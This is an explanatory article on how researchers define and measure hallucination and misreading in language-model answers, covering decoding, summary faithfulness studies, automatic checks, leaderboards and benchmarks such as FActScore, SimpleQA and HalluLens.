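# Hallucination and misinterpretation in free-form language-model answers: measurement and variation across paraphrases

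## What counts as a hallucination, a misreading and a paraphrase

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation is an answer, which reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement in an answer a hallucination if it is presented as fact but is false or lacks support in the source it should be based on. An answer can also fail through misinterpretation, or misreading, when the model answers a different question or follows a different instruction from the one the user intended.

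Hallucinations and misreadings can both appear or vanish when a user rewords the question, so a test that asks each question only once, in one wording, catches some errors and misses others by luck. Free-form answers, which a model writes in its own words with no list of options and no enforced syntax, may vary more than answers picked from a list. Whether they do depends partly on what one counts, and researchers use nearly every term involved in more than one sense.

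### How a model writes an answer

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. So an early pick matters a good deal. If an answer about the capital of Australia opens with "Sydney", the model scores every later token based on a text that already contains "Sydney".

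Temperature is a setting that changes how the scores become probabilities. In the standard form, which *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets out, the software divides each score $z$ by the temperature $T$ first:

$$P_T(t_i) = \frac{\exp(z(t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z(t_j)/T)}$$

Take invented scores of 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", and ignore all other tokens. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, "Canberra" takes everything. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) treats that limit as greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. (Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities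 together reach a chosen share $p$.)

Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, so in principle the same input always yields the same output, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. However, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reported that a temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical outputs in practice. At the time, people disagreed about whether floating-point arithmetic, the graphics processors or the model's architecture caused this.

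A repeatable answer can also be false. If "Sydney" has the top score, greedy decoding produces "Sydney" every time. Rewording the question can still change the answer, because a new wording is a new input with new scores. Suppose "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 2.0 to 1.9 under one wording and trails by the same margin under another. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the chance of "Canberra" falls from about 52.5% to 47.5%, which hardly anyone would notice, but with greedy decoding the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney".

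It therefore helps to separate within-wording variance, which appears across repeated samples of the same wording, from between-wording variance, which comes from changing the wording. Greedy decoding reduces within-wording variance to roughly zero, and in near-ties like this one it can make between-wording variance look larger.

### False, or unsupported by what?

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a user gives a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

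The two researchers are applying different standards, faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, such as a document in the prompt, while factuality is agreement with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted it, but noted that other authors had treated the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words synonymous.

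An answer can meet either standard while failing the other. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is then factual but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues discuss a summary that adds "2016" to a news article's account of Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London. The year is correct, but a reader could not get it from the article. They counted this as an extrinsic hallucination, which adds material, as opposed to an intrinsic one, which distorts material already in the source. However, they argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true.

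Liu and colleagues address this problem by requiring evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the answer into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes example, the reply is a hallucination if the evaluator's stated rule puts the passage above facts about the world, but not if it puts those facts first.

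This does not resolve every disagreement. If the article is the only source of truth, "2016" would seem to be unknown, and under Liu and colleagues' rule an unknown claim is not a hallucination unless the evaluator decides to treat claims missing from the source as false. Maynez and colleagues would count "2016" as a hallucination. The wider definition, false or unsupported, gives the same result as Maynez and colleagues' wherever the answer should rest on a source.

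Some authors define hallucination more narrowly. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. In their example, a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, as it would be under the wider definition. The narrower definition is useful for separating models that invent things from models that are out of date, but applying it requires some knowledge of the training data, which outsiders often lack.

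Definitions of hallucination also differ in how they treat confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term for overconfident, plausible falsehoods. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count only confident errors as hallucinations and classify any answer that expresses uncertainty separately. The phrase "presented as fact" also partly limits the term to confident errors. "The treaty dates from 1848" and "the treaty probably dates from 1848" are different claims, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as the same when splitting an answer into parts.

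### Right date, wrong event

The correct answer to the question "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" is November 1989. If a model writes "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987", that is a hallucination, because it gives the wrong date for the right event. The answer "East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961" is true, but it is a misreading because the question was about the wall's fall, not its construction.

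A fact-checker who looks at the sentence alone will pass the misreading. A scorer who compares dates with the reference answer will fail both sentences and record no difference between them. And if the model replies only "1961", nobody can tell which failure occurred: the number could be the correct date of construction or a bad guess at the date of the fall. (The sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in 1961" counts as a hallucination, because it is a false statement, even if a mix-up between the two events produced it.)

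Many authors do not distinguish hallucination from misreading. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types and counts conflicts with the user's instruction as faithfulness errors. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) does much the same. A "faithfulness" score may therefore measure whether an answer agrees with a document in one paper and whether it follows an instruction in another. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, treat failure to follow instructions as a separate kind of error. This distinction is useful in practice because giving a model better facts does little to fix an answer that was factually correct but addressed the wrong question.

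In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) break a query into its separate requirements and say that a model can omit a requirement or respond to one that isn't there. In their example of an omission, a user asks for explorers who sailed around the globe, particularly from Spain, and the model names Magellan, who was born in Portugal. They call both failures "intent hallucination" and use "misinterpretation" only for responding to an invented requirement, but both are misreadings in the sense used here.

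Their other example shows that one answer can fail in both ways. A user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't supply the article, and the model writes a summary anyway. The model has responded to a request that the user did not and could not make, and no source supports the summary, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Limits on the answer, and leave to abstain

A constrained format is any limit on the answer, and the common limits work quite differently.

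A list of answer options restricts the model to those options, which can rule out some misreadings. If a question about when the Berlin Wall fell offers only 1987, 1989 and 1991, the model cannot misread it and give the date of construction. The list also shows the model the correct answer. Kim and colleagues note that although one method that ranks candidate answers adds no facts, the candidates can still supply the right answer if they include it.

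Enforcing a syntax constrains the form of an answer but not its content. A developer may want the answer in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. The developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, or have the software block, at every step, any token that would break the syntax. Blocking guarantees a well-formed record, but the year in the "year" field may still be wrong.

Limiting an answer's length, for example to one sentence or at most five words, leaves fewer claims that could be false. It also removes context that would reveal a misreading, as with the bare answer "1961".

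Whether the model may abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", is separate from all of these. A list of options can include or omit "I don't know", and a JSON field can accept an empty value or require a number. Kalai and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a person's birthday and tells the model to reply with just the day and month if it knows them. The day-month pattern restricts the format, and the "if" permits abstention. An experimenter who compares free-form answers, with abstention allowed, against a list of options without it has changed two things, and cannot attribute a difference in results to either one alone.

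Kim and colleagues' class of expressed uncertainty includes both refusals and hedged guesses ("I am not sure but maybe..."). Strictly, abstention means declining to answer, so a hedged guess is not an abstention, because it still gives an answer that a scorer can mark right or wrong.

### What a study can reword

A prompt has several parts, and an experimenter can change any of them while leaving the others alone.

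A paraphrase rewords the question without changing its meaning, as when "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" becomes "When did the Berlin Wall come down?" A rewording can change the meaning even if the answer stays the same. For example, "When, in the year before German reunification, did the Berlin Wall fall?" adds a hint. Kim and colleagues therefore admit only paraphrases that add no hints.

The instruction is the part of the prompt that tells the model how to respond. Swapping "Answer briefly" for "Give only the answer" changes the instruction but not the question. Kim and colleagues list instruction variants separately from paraphrases. This is wise because one of their variants adds a line telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, which goes beyond rephrasing the request by allowing the model to abstain.

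Layout covers line breaks, labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", capital letters and the order of any answer options. A person would barely notice most of these changes, but they alter the string of tokens the model receives and can shift its scores.

The word "paraphrase" in a title does not show which of these an experimenter changed. Someone who shuffles answer options or rewrites the system's instructions may describe the work as a test of paraphrase or "prompt sensitivity", but the result may not show what happens when a user asks the same question in other words. This is a particular problem when comparing multiple-choice with free-form answers, because free-form answers have no options to shuffle. A figure for multiple-choice variation that includes shuffling therefore has no free-form counterpart.

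### The trouble with "confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation means telling false stories to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Writers on language models have borrowed the word and given it at least three incompatible meanings.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws during sampling). In their example, a model asked in identical words about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation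 in Large Language Models* uses the term in the same way.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a confident error that no paraphrase, instruction or decoding setting in the test corrects. If one of these changes does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people tend to answer with "two" although they know that it was Noah. This is also a misreading, since they are answering a question about Noah. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers, so the conflicting definitions do not come from separate groups unaware of each other's work.

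Some sources use "confabulation" as an umbrella term. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, applies it to any confidently stated false content and to outputs that diverge from the prompt, which includes misreadings. *Confabulation* (2024) likewise proposes the word as a better name for hallucination.

The sections that follow use "unstable error" and "persistent error" instead. An unstable error is a wrong answer that changes, or gives way to the correct one, when the wording changes. A persistent error is a wrong answer that recurs under all tested wordings. The terms do not map neatly onto the older ones. Suppose someone puts a question in several wordings, the first answer is wrong, and the model never expresses uncertainty:

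| Answers across wordings | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wrong, some correct | Confabulation, if the variation is arbitrary | Semantic illusion | Unstable error |
| All wrong, and different from one another | Confabulation, if the variation is arbitrary | Confabulation | Unstable error |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Persistent error |

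The middle row is the most likely to cause confusion. If a model gives a different false birthday for each wording of the question, its error is unstable, but it is still wrong every time.

Whether an error counts as "persistent" also depends on which wordings were tried. An eleventh wording can show that an error which survived ten was unstable, but further wordings cannot make an unstable error persistent. Kim and colleagues make the equivalent point about their own labels. Testing under more conditions can move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never back, because a correct answer still counts however many wrong ones follow.

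## Hallucination in machine-written summaries

Summaries are a good place to start counting hallucinations because an annotator needs only the source article to find unsupported details in a news summary. Checking whether those details are true may require other sources. In 2020, Maynez's team did both checks by hand. The systems they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use their categories and have spent years trying to automate their checks.

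### Contradicting the source or going beyond it

Take an invented source of two sentences: "The Harwick ferry stopped running on Monday after inspectors found a crack in its hull. Its operator, Norland Lines, expects repairs to take three weeks." Three systems summarize it:

- Summary A: "Repairs should keep the Harwick ferry in port for about three weeks."
- Summary B: "The Harwick ferry should be out of service for three months."
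- Summary C: "The Harwick ferry, which carries 400 passengers, should be out of service for three weeks."

Summary A is faithful to the source. Summary B contains an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source's figure of three weeks. Summary C contains an extrinsic hallucination because readers can't check its figure of 400 passengers against the source, even if the figure is right.

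Maynez and colleagues' intrinsic category is somewhat wider than outright contradiction. One system in the 2020 experiment described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". The article named Khan as a candidate and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, but did not say whether Khan had ever held the job. Maynez and colleagues still classed the error as intrinsic, because the system had built a false claim from names and titles in the article.

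### Five hundred BBC articles

The articles came from XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary that a journalist wrote to introduce it. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test portion and collected five summaries of each, one from the journalist and four from neural networks trained on XSum.

PtGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also used the article's topics. TranS2S and BertS2S were both Transformers, the design behind current language models. TranS2S started training from random values, while BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text. The team left out a fifth system, built on an early GPT model, because it scored badly on automatic measures.

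Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article. They highlighted every span of text that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic, with strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to decide whether the hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true. All figures below are percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer:

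| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

The last row is surprising because, by this standard, the journalists hallucinated more often than two of the four systems. The journalists' sentences introduced the articles, so they often contained facts that the text below did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that those facts were true without checking them. The systems learned to summarize from thousands of such sentences, so they learned to add details that were missing from the article, but they lacked a journalist's knowledge of what those details should be.

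Most of what they added was wrong. The 7.8% for BertS2S is a share of all its summaries, so about 11% of its hallucinated summaries were true (7.8 divided by 73.1). For the other three systems, the share was between 3% and 7%. Maynez and colleagues say that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but the figure calculated from their table is just under 90% for BertS2S. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators said it was, so the remainder includes some on which they disagreed.

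The headline rate of 73% to 79% depends on a similar choice. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries, or 93%, presumably because a summary needed a mark from only one annotator to be included. Counting words instead of summaries also changes the ranking. PtGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S, but annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, against 9,302 for BertS2S, because its unsupported passages were longer.

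These results give little evidence of how often a current chatbot hallucinates. They also don't measure how hallucination varies across repeated answers or paraphrased questions. Each system wrote one summary per article, using a search for high-probability text with no random sampling, and the task had no user question to reword.

### Why word overlap misses these errors

Human annotation is slow, so developers had long relied on automatic scores, above all ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. If the summary has $c$ words, the reference has $r$ words and they share $m$, the score is

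$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Suppose the reference for the ferry story is "The Harwick ferry should be out of service for three weeks", which has 11 words. Summary B, which says "three months", also has 11 words and shares 10 of them, so it scores 20/22, or 0.91. Summary C has 15 words, including all 11 in the reference, and scores 0.85. Summary A, the only faithful one, has 12 words, shares 7 and scores 0.61, well below both hallucinated summaries.

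Word-overlap scores give every word the same weight. A summary that wrongly changes "weeks" to "months" loses only one matching word, so it can score higher than an accurate paraphrase that changes several. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words in common, have the same weakness. BERTScore compares learned representations of the words instead of their spelling, which is fairer to synonyms, but it can also give credit for "months" in place of "weeks" because their meanings are related.

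ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the source. If the reference contains unsupported details, as most XSum references do, reproducing them raises a system's score.

Maynez and colleagues give an example from the story about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate. PtGen's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the first name, party and result wrong. The summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, above the best system's average of 38.4 over the 500 articles.

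### Entailment and question-answering checks

One alternative is to ask whether the source entails the summary, that is, whether the summary must be true if the source is. An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) is a classifier trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It takes the source and the summary and gives probabilities for three labels, which are entailed, contradiction and neutral (the source leaves the claim open). For the ferry story, a good model would label summary A as entailed, B as a contradiction and C as neutral.

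Question-answering checks involve more steps. One model writes questions that the summary answers, such as "How long should the ferry be out of service?" A second model answers each question from the source, and software compares the two sets of answers. For summary B, the answers "three months" and "three weeks" differ, which exposes the error. For summary C, the answers to that question match, so the check catches the error only if the first model also asks how many passengers the ferry carries.

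Maynez and colleagues tried both methods on their annotated summaries. They compared each automatic score's ranking of the summaries with human judgments of faithfulness, using Spearman's correlation (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match). Entailment reached 0.431, ROUGE-1 0.197, BERTScore 0.190 and question answering only 0.044.

Their examples show how the question-answering check failed. One system wrote that a South Yorkshire coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the article gave the same answer as the summary, "coal", so the check didn't detect the nonsensical explanation. The team suspected that errors also accumulated from one step to the next, because the question-generating model had been trained on human text and was now working from garbled summaries. This was an early version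 of the method, and a very low score for one implementation on one-sentence summaries doesn't show that the idea is unsound. *FEQA*, a question-answering framework for the same purpose, appeared in the same month.

Entailment did best, but 0.431 is only a moderate correlation. The classifier had been trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles. It was also more lenient than the annotators, classifying 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries as entailed when they found 26.9% faithful. It was still useful for choosing between summaries. Picking the one with the highest entailment probability from the four machine summaries of each article raised the share of faithful summaries from BertS2S's 26.9% to 31.5%, though the average ROUGE-1 score fell by about 2.5 points.

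A developer can also game an entailment score. A system that copies the article's first sentence will always pass, because an article entails each of its own sentences. Copying does reduce errors, however. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors became more frequent as summaries shared less wording with their sources. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this more directly by using a decoding constraint to push systems gradually away from copying. People judged 10,200 of the resulting summaries, and factuality generally dropped as copying decreased, at a rate that depended partly on the training data. A low hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model understands its sources, or that it sticks closely to their wording.

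### Language models as detectors

Another way to check for hallucination is to ask a large language model which text contains it. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, tested ten openly available models this way. Each model saw a source sentence and two candidate paraphrases or translations of it, and had to identify which one contained a hallucination. In one example, the hallucinated paraphrase changes the source's "three years" to thirty.

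They use "intrinsic" more broadly than the definition above, to cover any candidate that the source does not entail. If the source is "it is cold and wet", they count "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination because it adds wind, even though it doesn't contradict the source. They don't count "it is cold", which omits a detail but is still supported by the source.

The team wrote six prompts. Three used the word "hallucination", and two of those defined it. The other three asked which candidate contradicts the source, which supports it, and which is a bad paraphrase or translation. These change the instruction, so they are not strict paraphrases. Asking which candidate supports the source reverses the task, so the software had to flip those answers before scoring them.

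Here are the results for five of the models on 119 English paraphrase examples. The F1 score combines precision and recall, this time for the labels that the model assigned, and 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Lowest prompt | Highest prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
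| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-SW3-40B | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Gogoulou and colleagues conclude that performance varies between models but is consistent across prompts. Performance clearly does vary between models. The claim of consistency across prompts holds for Mixtral-8x7B, but much less well for Llama-3-8B, which went from useless to very good when the prompt asked which candidate supports the source. Gogoulou and colleagues themselves single out Mixtral-8x22B as unstable, and note that prompts with the word "hallucination" tended to hurt its performance and that of some of the Llama models.

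Consistent scores across prompts can also be a bad sign. On Swedish paraphrases, the small EuroLLM-1.7B had an F1 score between 0.32 and 0.34 with every prompt. If F1 is averaged over the two labels, a model that always names the same candidate would score about 0.33 on an evenly split test, whatever the prompt. GPT-SW3-20B did choose the first candidate for nearly every pair, and its instruction-tuned version often replied that it was hard to say without more context. The Mixtral models sometimes answered "both" or "neither", which the scoring software treated as invalid.

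An ordinary entailment model, much smaller than the best language models, scored 0.90 on the same English examples. Llama-3-70B scored higher with three of the six prompts and lower with the other three. On Swedish paraphrases, the entailment model scored 0.92, higher than any language model. In translation, at least one of Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had a higher average score than the entailment model in every direction except French to English.

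The entailment model had an advantage because it could not give an invalid answer. Gogoulou and colleagues compared its scores for the two candidates and picked whichever looked less entailed. Choosing the worse of two sentences is easier than deciding whether a single long summary contains any error. People had also made most of the bad candidates by hand, for example by changing a number, a name or a tense, and errors that a model produces itself may be harder to spot.

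### Current tests with a supplied document

The same question now matters mostly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and the model has to answer from them. Vectara, a company that sells RAG and hallucination-detection software, runs a leaderboard that tests this. In late 2025 it relaunched the leaderboard with harder material, more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens.

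The prompt requires a concise summary, no longer than 20% of the original, that uses only the passage, without inference or outside knowledge. The model may abstain with a fixed sentence if the text is unusable. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count, so a model could lower its rate by declining the difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate as well.

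Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Stronger models may invent more, but they may also write longer summaries, which have more room for an error, draw reasonable inferences that the prompt forbids, or write in a style that the detector is more likely to flag. The rates alone don't show which of these explain the difference.

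Hallucination rates were much higher on Vectara's new leaderboard than on the old one. Vectara attributes this to the longer and harder articles, and it did find higher rates on long and complex texts. But it also changed the prompt slightly, and since it gives each model only one wording, the published results don't show whether the prompt contributed.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara, reports that both trained detectors and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. It introduces FaithJudge, a judge that uses a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. The FaithJudge leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 16.1% for Claude 3.7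 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

In Google's FACTS Grounding test, models write detailed responses that must be based entirely on a supplied document. Judge models score the responses, and higher scores are better. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a third-party table for the original version, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview first at 87.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% and Flash-Lite at 84.1%. Google DeepMind (2025) released an updated version that December as part of a wider set of factuality tests.

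Flash-Lite's 84.1% on FACTS Grounding and its 3.3% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard are both meant to measure faithfulness to a document. They can't be compared by subtracting 84.1 from 100, because the tasks, required length and scorers differ. The same goes for comparing either figure with the 73% to 79% from 2020, when the systems had learned from journalists to add information missing from the article.

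## Hallucination in answers given from memory

When a model answers from memory, with no document in the prompt and no search, annotators have no given source to check the answer against. They have to choose a reference, such as Wikipedia or a list of agreed answers, and decide what to count. Researchers usually count claims when they test long answers and questions when they test short ones. They also need a rule for scoring "I don't know", and the choice of rule often determines which model scores best.

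### Counting claims in a long answer

If a biography contains thirty facts and twenty are right, marking the whole answer wrong throws away most of the information. Marking it sentence by sentence is only a little better. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore counted "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Their procedure had four steps:

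1. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and asked each model for a biography.
2. They set aside the answers in which the model abstained.
3. Annotators split each remaining biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft split by a language model.
4. Other annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

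An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of the answers it gave. One system wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023, but Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. The sentence splits into two facts, "Teixeira became an American citizen" and "this happened on November 25, 2023". Only the first is supported, so the sentence scores one out of two.

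InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that models put common facts such as nationality first, and that early errors lead to later ones. If so, a test that uses only short answers misses some of the errors in long ones.

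Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team automated it. Software retrieved Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a language model judged whether the fact was true. For each of the three systems, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score. The scores can be close even when individual judgments are wrong, because wrongly accepted facts can offset wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so it could overestimate the overall score.

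The scores are now out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, builds on the same two steps, extracting facts and validating them.

### What FActScore misses

FActScore doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The score also doesn't reward a model for saying more. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models of the time, had similar scores at the same size, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

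Vague claims are a related problem because every fact has the same weight. A model that can't give the year a politician took office can write "she held office in the twentieth century" and get as much credit as one that gives the right year. The team chose biographies partly because they tend to be specific, so vagueness is less of a problem there than it would be in, say, an essay on the causes of a war.

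In the human version, true claims that don't answer the question lower the score, because irrelevant facts stay in the total. Across ChatGPT's answers and abstentions, the shares were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% abstained. Leaving out the abstentions gives a score of 50.0/85.8, or 58.3%. The automatic version has no label for irrelevant claims. It counts any claim that the retrieved passages support in the model's favour, so an answer based on a misreading of the question can score well if its sentences are true.

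### Right, wrong or not attempted

Answers to short questions can be graded whole. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single agreed answer. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades.

One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. Naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because a hedged contradiction of the reference answer still counts as a contradiction. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does any response that leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it.

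Under that last rule, the imprecise answer "October 2018" would count as not attempted if the reference is October 23, 2018. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades, but its instructions to the judge list "incomplete" answers as incorrect and reserve the third grade for refusals, uncertainty and answers too vague to make a factual claim. It could therefore count "October 2018" as a hallucination rather than an abstention.

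Here are some of the 2024 results, in percent. The last column subtracts the incorrect share from the correct share:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | −14.5 |

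These error rates are much higher than a typical user would have seen, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, often because they are ambiguous (one asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying). Some answers marked incorrect may therefore be based on reasonable readings of a faulty question.

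GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and loses to it once errors cost a point. Wei and colleagues considered a compromise, the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts $a$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, the F-score works out as

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a}$$

Another guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$. For GPT-4o, which has an F-score of 38.4%, that threshold is about 19%. Wei and colleagues point out this kind of loophole and say that subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer closes it.

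They also asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. The more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview the two rates roughly matched. But this measures only within-wording variance. (Researchers have since run SimpleQA under 12 prompt templates.)

### HalluLens

Models can memorize a fixed set of questions if it leaks into their training data. Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens to avoid this by generating new questions for each evaluation, mostly from Wikipedia pages. It has one task for short answers, one for long answers and one that asks about things that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses all three tasks.

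The short-answer task, PreciseWikiQA, consists of 5,000 questions that call for a word or a phrase, a limit that may itself affect the error rate. Bang and colleagues assume that the models trained on Wikipedia, so they treat every abstention as a "false refusal". A judge model first decides whether the model abstained and, if not, whether the answer was right. These are averages over three runs, in percent:

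| Model | Abstained | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it also answered about 43% of all the questions incorrectly, compared with 12% for Llama-3.1-405B. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17% of the questions, probably the ones that were easiest for it. Its measured hallucination rate is therefore not based on the same questions as that of Mistral-7B, a model of similar size with a far higher rate.

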